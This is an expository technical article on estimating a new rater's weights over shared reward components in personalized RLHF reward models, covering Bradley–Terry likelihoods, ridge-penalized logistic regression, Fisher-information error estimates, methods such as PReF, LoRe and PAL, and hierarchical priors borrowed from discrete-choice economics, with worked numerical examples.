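# Estimating a new rater's reward weights from a few comparisons

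## Shared reward components and a new rater's weights

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to fit a language model to what people want. Raters read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a function that gives any response a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The standard reward model gives a response the same score for every rater. An alternative that took shape in 2025 scores responses separately for each rater, combining a few shared scoring functions using weights specific to that rater. Once developers have learned the shared functions, they only need to infer a new rater's weights, using between five and fifty comparisons.

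The case for personal scores is that people disagree about which answer is better. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a subjective question with two possible answers, where 51% of the audience prefer one and 49% the other. A system that cannot tell people apart can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or it can draw answers in proportion to their popularity, which leaves everybody unhappy about half the time.

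They restate this as a game. Let z(h) be the probability that rater h prefers the first answer. A player who picks an answer without knowing the rater can expect at best max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), where E is the average over raters. A player who knows the rater can expect E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never smaller. If everyone in the 51/49 audience is sure of their own view, the two values are 0.51 and 1. If everyone shares the same view, the two values are equal, and a model that distinguishes raters may need more data to reach the same accuracy. The possible gain therefore depends on how much raters disagree, and a model can achieve it only if their disagreement has a pattern it can learn.

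When one rater prefers a formal response to a casual one and another prefers the reverse, a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons scores the two responses about equally, as Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. This pooled model, called the population reward, is still the natural fallback for a new rater, and personal weights are worth estimating only if they predict that rater's choices better.

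The other extreme is to train a separate reward model for each rater, but few raters will label enough comparisons for this. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the answers of one simulated rater at a time and needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per person in PRISM, a dataset of conversations and preferences from about 1,500 people in 75 countries.

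### The Bradley–Terry model and the linear reward

To learn a reward from choices, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Work in this area almost always adopts the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y to another response y′ is then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

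The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Raters may therefore choose the response with the lower reward, but they do so less often as the difference grows. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction.

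The second assumption concerns the reward itself. For rater u it is a weighted sum,

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y).

All raters share the reward components, the functions φ_1 to φ_K, and rater u has a weight vector w_u of K numbers. If there are two components, brevity and formality, a rater with weights (2, −1) prefers short responses and, less strongly, casual ones.

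In practice, the components are outputs of a neural network and have no names. Barreto and colleagues took a language model with two billion parameters and replaced its final layer with one output per component. In their experiments for *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) left a pretrained reward model unchanged and learned only a linear map from its internal representation of a response, which has 4,096 numbers, to the K component scores. Shenfeld and colleagues used six or eight components, while Barreto and colleagues used up to 128.

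Putting the two assumptions together simplifies matters considerably. For a comparison in which the rater preferred y⁺ to y⁻, define the difference vector

d = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻).

The probability of the rater's choice is σ(w_u · d), so the prompt and responses affect it only through the K numbers in the difference vector d, and the weights affect it only through the single number w_u · d. For any vector v with v · d = 0, σ((w_u + v) · d) = σ(w_u · d), so the comparison cannot distinguish w_u from w_u + v. For example, a choice between two equally formal responses gives no information about the weight on formality, even if the rater makes it a hundred times. Evidence on all K weights requires at least K comparisons with linearly independent difference vectors, and even then each answer gives only one noisy bit about w_u · d rather than its value.

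Barreto and colleagues give several reasons for using a weighted sum rather than something more flexible, and two matter most here. First, once the components are fixed, finding a new rater's weights is ordinary logistic regression, a convex problem that works well with little data. Second, methods already exist for steering a language model towards a weighted sum of rewards whose weights become known only at deployment. They concede that keeping adaptation simple makes training demanding, since the components have to capture all the complexity. If a new rater cares about something that no component registers, no choice of weights can express it.

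### Learning the components from seen raters

The components come from seen raters, the people whose comparisons are available during training. Compared with ordinary RLHF data, the only extra requirement is a label that says which rater made each comparison. Developers then choose the components and all the seen raters' weights together, so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is joint maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimizing

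Σ_u Σ_i log(1 + exp(−w_u · d_ui)),

where d_ui is the difference vector of rater u's i-th comparison and depends on the components. Versions differ in small ways that affect who counts. Bose and colleagues average the loss within each rater, which gives every rater equal influence. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, pool all comparisons, so that raters who answered more questions have more say.

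Fitting is difficult because both factors in the product w_u · d_ui are unknown. With one rater, one component and one comparison, the loss is log(1 + exp(−wd)), where w and d are single numbers. The loss is 0.31 at both w = d = 1 and w = d = −1, but 0.69 at the midpoint, w = d = 0. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so this loss is not convex. With thousands of raters and a neural network in place of d, the loss has many local minima. Shenfeld and colleagues report that training is sensitive to where it starts and can end in degenerate solutions, with rater vectors that carry no information.

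Their method, PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), therefore begins from a calculated starting point. Arrange the data in a matrix A with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses, and enter 1 where the rater preferred the first response and 0 where the rater preferred the second. Behind A there is, on the Bradley–Terry assumption, a matrix P of preference probabilities. Applying the inverse of σ to each entry of P gives a matrix of reward differences, and that matrix is exactly the product of the raters' weights and the pairs' difference vectors. If P were known, ordinary matrix factorization would recover such a product. Since only A is available, Shenfeld and colleagues treat it as a noisy stand-in for P and proceed in three steps:

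1. They compute a singular value decomposition of A. This writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a profile over raters and a profile over pairs, ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for. Keeping the K largest patterns gives initial weights and initial component differences.
2. They train the network to reproduce those component differences, using squared error.
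3. They continue training network and weights together on the likelihood.

When Shenfeld and colleagues replaced this starting point with a random one, results varied much more across ten training runs, especially for new raters. The decomposition requires several raters to judge the same pairs, which rarely happens in real data. PRISM has no such overlap, so they used a language model to simulate PRISM participants, with 50 simulated judgements per pair.

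Another common method alternates between estimating the raters' weights and improving the components, holding one fixed while updating the other. When the components are fixed, estimating each rater's weights is a small, separate problem. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this method and applies the same linear weighting to preferences between generated images.

### Moving a matrix between components and weights

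Shenfeld and colleagues also noticed that either the components or the weights tended to grow very large during training. They traced this to a property of the model itself. Let R be any invertible K × K matrix. Replace the components φ by Rφ and every weight vector w by (R⁻¹)ᵀw. Then

((R⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Rφ) = wᵀR⁻¹Rφ = w · φ.

The two versions produce identical rewards and predicted probabilities for every rater and every pair, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

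The components b + f and b − f can represent the same rewards as brevity b and formality f. With these new components, the rater whose weights were (2, −1) has weights (0.5, 1.5), because 0.5(b + f) + 1.5(b − f) = 2b − f. The rater's preferences are the same, even though both weights are now positive and neither component measures brevity alone. A weight vector therefore has meaning only alongside its components, and weights from one training run can't be used with the components of another.

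To keep sizes from growing without limit, PReF penalizes the squared length of the weight vectors, which Shenfeld and colleagues found made training more stable. This penalty does not determine a unique set of components, because rotating a weight vector changes its individual weights but not its length. Eldagla and colleagues instead penalize the size of the resulting reward direction, which is the same under every R. They interpret only quantities that R leaves unchanged, namely a direction common to the population and a direction for each rater, not individual components. Shenfeld and colleagues do name components, by finding the principal axes along which the component scores vary most and then asking a language model to label the extremes. On simulated raters, this gave labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to the traits built into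 the simulation.

Bose and colleagues narrow the choice of R differently in LoRe. They require each rater's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which makes each rater a mixture of the components and rules out most matrices R. This restriction also makes the model less expressive. With a single component, every rater gets the same reward, and representing two raters with opposite tastes takes two opposed components, whereas signed weights need only one. Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic raters built to disagree, where signed weights on one component predicted choices as well as LoRe did with two.

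### From recommender systems to language models

The idea of sharing components across people is older than language models. Recommender systems have long faced the cold-start problem of having no data on a new customer, and a standard tool in that field is to factor the table of customers and items into a few shared factors and a short vector per customer. Collaborative ranking applies this to comparisons. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, assume a low-rank user-by-item matrix of scores and Bradley–Terry choices between items; they credit earlier researchers with the first models of this kind. Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, independently analysed a very similar algorithm. In theory, sharing greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. Park and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors,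 about r(1 + d₂/d₁) comparisons per user are necessary and sufficient, where r is the rank, d₁ the number of users and d₂ the number of items. With as many users as items this is about 2r, whereas the number for a user modelled alone grows with the number of items.

When collaborative ranking is applied to a language model, each item is a prompt together with a response. A table can't hold a column for every item, as it could for a shop's catalogue, because the number of possible texts grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length, as Bose and colleagues observe. Shared reward components therefore have to be functions that can score texts nobody has seen before. Three groups proposed such components in March and April 2025: Shenfeld and colleagues with PReF, Barreto and colleagues with reward-feature models, and Bose and colleagues with LoRe. Barreto and colleagues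 describe the three architectures as the same, with different emphases. They analyse how the error depends on the numbers of raters and examples, while Shenfeld and colleagues concentrate on the optimization and on choosing informative questions. Later proposals keep the weighted sum but change how the weights are obtained. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns a starting weight vector together with the components. Lee and colleagues use a network to infer a probability distribution for each rater's preferences, then compute the weights by a fixed formula from the distance between that distribution and a set of shared ones, one for each component.

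### A new rater with three answers

A small example with two learned reward components, brevity and formality, is enough to compare the methods. A new rater with unknown weights w = (w₁, w₂) has answered three questions.

| Difference vector | Response the rater chose | Probability of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | one unit briefer, equally formal | σ(w₁) |
| (1, 1) | one unit briefer and one unit more formal | σ(w₁ + w₂) |
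| (0, −1) | equally brief, one unit less formal | σ(−w₂) |

For all these choices to be more likely than not, the weights must satisfy w₁ > 0, w₂ < 0 and w₁ + w₂ > 0. The weights that do so form a wedge in the plane and describe someone who likes brevity, dislikes formality, and cares more about brevity. If weights had to be non-negative, as in LoRe, the whole wedge would be excluded, and expressing the dislike of formality would require a third component that rewards casual language.

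The wedge suggests what the rater's weights might be, but three answers are weak evidence. If we treat the answers as independent, the weights (2, −1) give all three a joint probability of 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.47. The weights (1, 1) lie outside the wedge and describe someone who enjoys formality, but they still give the same answers a probability of about 0.17.

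## Fitting the weights when the components are fixed

The weights (2, −1) made the rater's three answers more probable than the weights (1, 1) did. The most direct way to estimate w is to find the weight vector that makes the answers most probable. With the components fixed, the difference vectors d₁ to dₙ of the rater's n comparisons are known, so the task is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several inputs. The inputs are the K entries of a difference vector, and the coefficients are the K weights.

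Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, and minimize

L(w) = Σ_i log(1 + exp(−w · d_i)) + (λ/2)|w|²,

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Statisticians call this a ridge penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues use it for new raters in PReF. Their printed formula adds the penalty to a log-likelihood, which would reward large weights if one maximized it, but their matrix of second derivatives has the right sign, so this looks like a misprint.

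### Gradient, Hessian and convexity

Write p_i = σ(w · d_i) for the probability that the weights w give to the rater's i-th choice. The gradient, which lists the slope of the loss along each weight, is

∇L(w) = −Σ_i (1 − p_i) d_i + λw.

A step downhill therefore adds to w a little of each difference vector, in proportion to 1 − p_i. Answers that w already predicts with confidence have almost no effect, and answers that w makes improbable have the most. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is

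H(w) = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ + λI,

where d_i d_iᵀ is the K × K matrix of products of the entries of d_i, and I is the identity matrix. For any vector v,

vᵀH(w)v = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)(v · d_i)² + λ|v|²,

and this is never negative. The loss is therefore convex, and if λ is positive it has exactly one minimum.

Fitting only the weights is a convex problem, so the fit reaches the same weights from any starting point, unlike joint training of components and weights. This matters most when data are scarce, because a rater who has answered ten questions has given too few answers to set some aside for choosing among several training runs. But convexity only guarantees the best fit to those ten answers, which may still be far from the rater's real weights.

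### Three answers and no finite estimate

In the running example, every weight vector in the wedge predicts all three answers correctly. Statisticians call such data perfectly separable. If we multiply (2, −1) by a number c, the loss without the penalty is 0.75 at c = 1 and 0.013 at c = 5, and it approaches zero as c grows. No finite weight vector reaches zero loss, so the unpenalized estimate doesn't exist, and an optimizer will keep increasing the weights for as long as it runs.

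Separation is usual when there are few answers. If n is at most K and the difference vectors are linearly independent, the equations w · d_i = 1 always have a solution, so some weight vector reproduces whatever the rater answered. Separation remains common for larger n. Suppose a rater answers by tossing a coin and the difference vectors are in general position. A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that the chance that some weight vector fits every answer is still one half at n = 2K. For two components and three questions, the chance is three quarters. A perfect fit to a handful of answers is therefore very weak evidence that the components describe the rater.

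Adding the penalty with λ = 1 gives a finite estimate. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

λw = Σ_i (1 − p_i) d_i.

Solving this numerically gives about (0.69, −0.11), which is easy to check. With these weights the reward differences for the three answers are 0.69, 0.58 and 0.11, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.64 and 0.53, and the values of 1 − p_i are 0.33, 0.36 and 0.47. The right-hand side is then

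0.33 (1, 0) + 0.36 (1, 1) + 0.47 (0, −1) = (0.69, −0.11).

The estimate describes a rater who moderately likes brevity and is nearly indifferent to formality. The formality weight is small because the rater chose the more formal response once and the less formal one once. At w = 0, where every p_i is one half, the effects of these two answers on the formality weight cancel exactly. The weight ends up slightly negative because brevity partly explains the choice of the briefer, more formal response, which leaves the other answer with more influence. The weights (2, −1) make the answers twice as probable as the estimate does (0.47 against 0.23), but their penalty is 2.5 rather than 0.25, so their total loss is higher (3.25 against 1.73).

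The value of λ affects more than the size of the weights. The last column below gives the predicted probability that the rater prefers a response that is one unit briefer but three units more formal.

| λ | Estimated weights | Brevity weight relative to formality weight | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.69, −0.11) | 6.1 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | (2.51, −0.97) | 2.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | (5.45, −2.51) | 2.2 | 0.11 |

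The same three answers can support opposite predictions, depending on λ. As λ shrinks, the estimate grows without limit and its direction approaches that of (2, −1), which satisfies the three answers by the widest margin. Developers can't tell from the new rater's answers which λ is right, so they have to choose it on seen raters, by hiding most of each person's comparisons and checking which value best predicts the hidden ones. The chosen value holds only for one set of components, since doubling every component score halves the weights a rater needs.

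A ridge penalty can be read as a prior in which each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. Minimizing L(w) then gives the most probable weights given the rater's comparisons. For a rater who has answered nothing, these weights are all zero, so every response gets a reward of zero. The weights of seen raters usually provide a better guess, so some methods centre the penalty on their average instead.

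Stopping the optimizer early has a similar effect. Barreto and colleagues' adaptation loss has no penalty, but they run gradient descent with a small step size and process only about 384 examples per new rater, counting repeats, so the weights cannot move far from their starting values. Stopping before the minimum loses part of the benefit of convexity, though, because the result again depends on the starting point.

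### How large the error is

Suppose that the Bradley–Terry model holds and the rater's true weights are w*. At w* the gradient of the unpenalized loss isn't exactly zero, because the answers are random, but it is zero on average. Each comparison contributes a random vector with covariance p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ, and the comparisons are independent, so the covariance of the whole gradient is

F = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ.

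This matrix is the Fisher information, and it equals the Hessian without the penalty. Close to w* the gradient changes roughly linearly, with slope F. Since the gradient is zero at the estimate ŵ,

ŵ − w* ≈ −F⁻¹ ∇L(w*).

The covariance of the error is then approximately F⁻¹ F F⁻¹ = F⁻¹. The square roots of its diagonal entries are the standard errors of the individual weights.

If p_i(1 − p_i) is unrelated to the difference vectors and has average v, the formula gives an average squared error of about K/(nv) in the predicted reward difference for a new pair of responses similar to those already judged. The error grows with K because each component adds a weight to estimate from the same answers, and it shrinks with n because each answer adds to F. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the average squared error is at least 4K/n. With six components and 40 answers, that is 0.6, so the typical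 error is at least 0.77. With 32 components and the same answers, the typical error is at least 1.8, enough to turn a predicted probability of 0.73 into one of 0.31.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound with the same dependence for one of its models. For a new rater with m comparisons, part of the bound on excess error scales as √(K/m), so halving that part requires four times as many comparisons.

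For the running example, the formula gives standard errors of 2.2 for brevity and 1.9 for formality if the true weights are (2, −1). Repeating the three questions fifteen times, for 45 answers, would reduce the error for formality to about 0.5. The approximation assumes many answers and isn't accurate for three, but it does indicate that three answers leave the weights very uncertain. With λ = 1, one can add the identity matrix to F and treat the inverse as the remaining uncertainty about the weights. The standard deviation of each weight is 1 before the first question, and the three answers reduce the two values only to 0.84 and 0.83. With an estimate of −0.11 for formality, even the sign of that weight remains very uncertain.

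Eldagla and colleagues saw the effect of such noise in Community Alignment, a preference dataset from about 15,000 people in five countries. Fitting individual adjustments from five comparisons per person made predictions 1.2 percentage points less accurate than using the population's weights alone.

The factor p(1 − p) determines how much each answer contributes. It is 0.25 when the rater is equally likely to choose either response, 0.20 at a reward difference of 1, and 0.05 at a difference of 3. Suppose again that the true weights are (2, −1). If one response is a unit briefer and a unit less formal than another, the rater will choose it 95% of the time. That choice indicates that w · d is positive but gives little information about its size, since differences of 3 and 5 nearly always produce the same answer. If the response is instead one unit briefer and two units more formal, the rater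 is indifferent. A small change in the weights then changes the probability noticeably, so repeated answers to such questions measure how much extra formality the rater will accept for one unit of brevity.

A rater's indifference between two responses is informative only if the responses differ. Two nearly identical responses also give a probability of about one half, but their difference vector d is close to zero, and so is d dᵀ. In the most informative comparisons, the responses have large differences that cancel out under the rater's weights. Finding such comparisons requires a rough estimate of those weights, so methods for choosing questions use the current Hessian.

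Shenfeld and colleagues also use the Hessian to build a confidence region that doesn't rely on having many answers. The region is an ellipsoid around the estimate, long in the directions the answers leave uncertain. To make it easy to compute, they evaluate the Hessian only at the estimate, but their proof then needs a radius that grows exponentially with K. The ellipsoid is therefore useful for comparing uncertainty across directions, but its guaranteed size is too large to narrow down a particular rater's weights much.

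### Signed weights, mixtures and ideal points

So far the weights could be positive or negative. For new raters, Bose and colleagues minimize the same logistic loss without a penalty and keep LoRe's rule that weights are non-negative and sum to one. The problem stays convex, and because the weights are bounded, an estimate exists even when the answers are perfectly separable.

In the running example, the best weights under this rule are (1, 0), all brevity and no formality. With a third component that rewards casual language, the best weights are still all on brevity, (1, 0, 0). The sum is fixed, so any weight on casual language has to be taken from brevity, and with only three answers, that makes the data less probable. If all component scores were three times larger, the estimate would be about (0.80, 0, 0.20). The scale of the components therefore limits how strong a preference can be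 under LoRe's rule, and the single scale learned in training has to suit all raters.

PAL describes a rater by an ideal response rather than by a list of likes and dislikes. It builds on the ideal point model from psychology, in which people prefer whatever lies closest to their own ideal. Chen and colleagues give it two forms. In PAL-A, a shared function f places responses in a space, and a rater's ideal point a is a mixture of K prototype points, a = Σ_k w_k p_k, again with non-negative weights that sum to one. Only these weights are new for a new rater. The reward is minus the squared distance, which expands to

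−|f(x) − f(a)|² = −|f(x)|² + 2 f(a) · f(x) − |f(a)|²,

where x stands for a response together with its prompt. The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in a comparison. What is left is a linear reward on the coordinates of f(x), plus the term −|f(x)|², which counts equally for everyone. This shared term allows a rater to like an intermediate amount of something. A rater whose ideal is 200 words can prefer a response of that length to both a shorter and a longer one, whereas a weight on a component that simply measures length cannot express this.

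If f is linear, f(a) is the same mixture of the points f(p_k), and fitting w is logistic regression with a known constant added for each comparison. Chen and colleagues prove their bound for this case. In their experiments, f includes a two-layer neural network, so f(a) depends nonlinearly on w and the loss is no longer guaranteed to have a single minimum.

PAL-B keeps the reward linear in the weights. It takes the inner product of the response vector f(response) with a direction that depends on the prompt, and each rater's direction is a mixture of K prototype directions g_k. The reward is therefore Σ_k w_k g_k(prompt) · f(response), where each inner product is a component. Bose and colleagues note that this makes PAL-B a special case of their general form. All the vectors have length one, so two rewards can differ by at most 2. With a plain logistic function, no predicted probability could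 exceed 0.88, so another part of the model has to rescale the rewards.

LoRe and PAL represent a new rater as a mixture of learned prototypes, so a rater whom no mixture fits gets the nearest one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for PAL. PReF's signed weights don't have this limit, but its ridge penalty makes unusual raters look more moderate than they are until they have given enough answers.

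Eldagla and colleagues measured how much the sign constraint reduces accuracy. They created 60 synthetic raters with positive and negative preferences over ten concepts, such as diversity and writing style, and had them all judge the same pool of 1,200 responses. Raters disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. The table gives the accuracy on prompts outside the models' training data.

| Weights | One component | Two components |
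|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, summing to one (LoRe) | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Signed, with a ridge penalty | 0.89 | not needed for this comparison |

With one component, LoRe must give all 60 raters the same ranking, which does little better than chance when they disagree this strongly. A signed weight can reverse the ranking for some raters, but LoRe needs a second, opposed component to do the same.

In general, the constraint requires one extra component, not twice as many. Three vectors arranged like the corners of a triangle around the origin have mixtures in every direction of the plane, and K + 1 vectors can do the same in K dimensions. The result at one component is therefore the extreme case. A single signed component can only divide raters into two groups with opposite rankings, so an accuracy of 0.89 means that most of the simulated raters' disagreement lay along one line, despite the ten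 concepts.

Real raters seem to need the reversal far less often. Eldagla and colleagues ran one-component fits to 200 people from Community Alignment, repeated with five random seeds, and found a negative overall weight in only 13 of the 1,000 fits. If few people want the opposite of what the majority wants, allowing negative weights can't improve predictions much.

### How many components to use

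The number of components, K, must be large enough for the model to represent what a rater wants, but small enough for the rater's answers to determine the weights. Published values of K range from two to more than thirty, but they come from very different settings.

| Source | Raters | Comparisons per rater | Finding or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | a language model playing PRISM participants | 40 | gains flatten beyond 6 |
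| Barreto and colleagues | formulas over 13 hidden features | 10 to 90 | 32 or more work best |
| Chen and colleagues | two groups with opposite tastes in summary length | 10 | 2 |
| Eldagla and colleagues | 200 people from Community Alignment | median of 225 | little difference between 1 and 20 |

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the flattening at six coincided with a bend in the singular values of their training matrix, and that patterns beyond the bend explained little of the raters' choices. They suggest looking for this bend as an easy way to choose K. However, the bend depends on how the raters in the training data disagree, not on how many answers a new rater will give.

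The raters of Barreto and colleagues differ in many more ways. Each one likes or dislikes each of 13 measurable features, such as sentence length or the share of adverbs, which makes 8,192 possible raters. They always choose the response with the higher score, so the Bradley–Terry error formula doesn't apply to them, and an extra weight adds less error than it would if some answers were wrong. Thirteen perfectly learned components would be enough, so 32 probably work better because the network spreads the hidden features over more outputs than necessary. The model still needed a fair number of answers. With 32 components, its accuracy was 59% after five comparisons, 71% after ten and 77% after thirty.

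Ten answers can help estimate 32 weights because the penalized estimate, which satisfies λw = Σ_i (1 − p_i) d_i, is always a combination of the difference vectors that the rater has judged. Ten answers can therefore move it in at most ten directions, and it stays at zero in all the others. The number of weights that the data effectively determine is the sum of μ/(μ + λ) over the eigenvalues μ of F, which never exceeds the number of answers. In the running example with λ = 1, this sum is 0.6, so three answers determine a little over half of one weight. With a suitable penalty, surplus components are therefore less harmful than the bound of 4K/n suggests.

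The penalty cannot make up for unsuitable components. Barreto and colleagues also took an ordinary reward model, trained without regard to who made each comparison, and fitted the 1,024 weights of its last layer to each new rater. With ten answers, this did no better than leaving the model unadapted. They conclude that such features don't capture how people differ. The experiment changed both the features and the number of weights, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the failure.

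Chen and colleagues used two components, a natural choice for their version of Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, in which a majority prefers longer summaries and a minority shorter ones. Meta Reward Modeling, the method of *One Adapts to Any*, also works with two. In Community Alignment, the number of components made little difference because the individual weights added nothing measurable to the shared direction, which one component is enough to represent.

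Bose and colleagues choose K by validation, trying values between 2 and 50 on held-out data. For new raters, such a test is most informative if some seen raters are left out of training altogether and the model gets only as many of their answers as a newcomer would give. A value of K that suits people with 200 comparisons may be far too large for someone with ten.

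## Learning a starting point from earlier raters

Developers can pull a new rater's weights towards the typical weights of earlier raters instead of towards zero. If most earlier raters like brief responses, a new rater probably does too, and the new rater's own answers can then correct that expectation. Statisticians do this with a hierarchical model, and machine-learning researchers use a closely related method in which they train the starting point for gradient descent.

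### A population of weight vectors

A hierarchical model treats raters' weights as draws from a common distribution. Let g(w) be its density, for instance a normal density with mean m and covariance matrix S. Once a new rater has answered some questions, Bayes' rule gives the density of that rater's weights:

h(w | answers) = g(w) × σ(w · d₁) × … × σ(w · dₙ) / P(answers).

The denominator P(answers) is the probability of the same answers from a rater picked at random from the population.

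Economists use this model for choices among products. *Individual-Level Parameters*, a chapter of Train's (2009) textbook on discrete choice, introduces the model with the example of anglers choosing where to fish. The weight anglers put on a campground at the site has a mean of 0.116 and a standard deviation of 1.655, so about 53% of them like campgrounds and 47% dislike them. The mean alone is little help in predicting what one angler wants, and Train asks where in the distribution a particular angler lies.

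Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, estimate a person's weights in two stages. Their model, the mixed logit, reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with random weights when there are only two options. They first choose the population's parameters, here m and S, to make everyone's recorded choices as probable as possible. This is a form of empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data. P(answers) has no simple formula, so they draw many weight vectors from g, compute the probability of a person's whole series of choices under each one, and average these probabilities. To estimate one person's weights, they then average the weight vectors, counting each in proportion to how probable it makes that person's choices.

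Averaging over g matters because the seen raters' individual estimates have the wrong spread. Noise makes unpenalized estimates vary more than real tastes, while pulling estimates towards a mean makes them vary less. Revelt and Train simulated customers whose tastes had a standard deviation of 1. The estimated tastes had a standard deviation of about 0.41 after one choice, 0.82 after ten and 0.95 after fifty. A prior built from the one-choice estimates would be far too narrow and would pull new raters' estimates too close to the mean.

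In the simulation, the average error in an estimated taste fell from 0.80 before any choice to 0.72 after one, 0.45 after ten, 0.35 after twenty and 0.25 after fifty. These figures understate the error for a real newcomer, because Revelt and Train gave the procedure the true population distribution, and each simulated choice was among three options rather than two.

### The same three answers with a learned mean

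With a normal prior, the most probable weights minimize

Σ_i log(1 + exp(−w · d_i)) + ½(w − m)ᵀS⁻¹(w − m).

This is the ridge-penalized loss, except that the penalty pulls the weights towards m instead of zero, and S replaces the single number λ. The problem is still convex. A rater who hasn't answered any comparisons gets the weights m, which give roughly the population reward.

Suppose the seen raters' weights for brevity and formality have a mean of (0.5, 0.5), a variance of 1 each and no correlation. The three answers from the running example now give an estimate of about (1.00, 0.19), compared with (0.69, −0.11) when the penalty pulled towards zero. The answers move the estimate by (0.50, −0.31) from that mean. They raise the brevity weight by less than before because the starting weights already predict a preference for brief responses, and they lower the formality weight by more because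 the third answer, a choice of the less formal response, is now unexpected.

Whether the new estimate is better depends on who gave the answers. A rater with the weights (2, −1) used earlier would give these three answers about twice as often as a rater with weights (1, 0.5). But weights near (1, 0.5) are about eight times as common in this population as weights near (2, −1), so after three answers they are still about four times as probable. The last column below shows the predictions for a response that is one unit briefer and three units more formal than the alternative.

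| Weights | Source | Probability of preferring that response |
|---|---|---|
| (0.69, −0.11) | estimate pulled towards zero | 0.59 |
| (1.00, 0.19) | estimate pulled towards the population mean | 0.83 |
| (1, 0.5) | a typical rater | 0.92 |
| (2, −1) | an atypical rater | 0.27 |

The learned mean brings the prediction much closer to the truth for the typical rater but takes it further away for the atypical one, whose weights are (2, −1). About one rater in ten is at least that far from the mean. The estimate even has the wrong sign on formality for the atypical rater, but that sign is too uncertain to trust, since the three answers raise the probability that the rater dislikes formality from 31% to about 41%. If the rater gives the same answers to the same questions again, the estimate becomes (1.34, −0.05), which has the right sign.

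Correlations between weights can speed this up. Suppose earlier raters who like brevity tend to dislike formality, with a correlation of −0.5. The three answers then give (1.12, 0.00), because evidence that the rater likes brevity is now also evidence against formality. The covariance matrix thus provides information about components the rater has answered no questions about.

### Typical and atypical raters

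A simple case shows how far from the mean a rater can be and still benefit. Take a single weight with population standard deviation τ, and let F be the Fisher information in the rater's answers. If estimates are roughly normal, pulling towards the mean reduces a rater's expected squared error, compared with an unpenalized fit, whenever

(distance from the mean)² < 2τ² + 1/F.

With τ = 1 and five answers that each contribute 0.2 to F, the rule implies that raters within 1.73 standard deviations of the mean benefit, which is 92% of a normal population. The expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.25 for a rater at the mean, but rises to 2.5 for a rater three standard deviations away. With more answers, the share of raters who benefit declines towards 84%, but the gains and losses become small.

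Revelt and Train found a similar division among real people. In their survey, 361 residential electricity customers each made 8 to 12 choices among four hypothetical suppliers, which differed in price, contract length and how well customers knew the company. Revelt and Train set aside each customer's last choice and used a model to predict it. The model gave the chosen supplier an average probability of 0.35 using the population distribution alone, and 0.50 when it also used the customer's earlier choices. The probability rose for 260 customers, by 0.26 on average, and fell for the other 101, by 0.12 on average.

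Atypical customers could also benefit. The average customer disliked long contracts, with a weight of −0.21 per year, but the first customer in the data had an estimated weight of 0.20. Seven to eleven choices were enough to give a customer's estimate the opposite sign from the population mean, though a choice among four suppliers provides more information than a choice between two responses.

One of Revelt and Train's explanations for the 101 losses is that the last question sometimes involved trade-offs that the earlier ones had not tested. They had also dropped attributes that did not matter significantly to the population as a whole, though some of these might have mattered to individuals. They suggest keeping such attributes when estimating personal tastes. Learned reward components carry the same risk, since training on everyone's comparisons gives little reason to keep a component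 that only a few people care about.

The shape of the prior matters too. If half of all raters want formal responses and the other half want casual ones, a normal prior peaks between the two groups, where there may be no raters. *P-GenRM* (2026), a method for personalized reward models that generate text, uses several starting points. It clusters earlier users by their described preferences, then refines the cluster centres using those users' past choices. The refined centres can serve as priors for new users who have given little feedback.

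Developers can check a prior against the earlier raters. If the model is right, averaging the densities h(w | answers) over those raters should reproduce g. Revelt and Train ran this check with normal priors, allowing for uncertainty in the population's parameters. For two pricing plans, the averages differed from the fitted means and were closer to the means from a better-fitting model. The discrepancy disappeared when they held the parameters at their best estimates, and they could not explain why.

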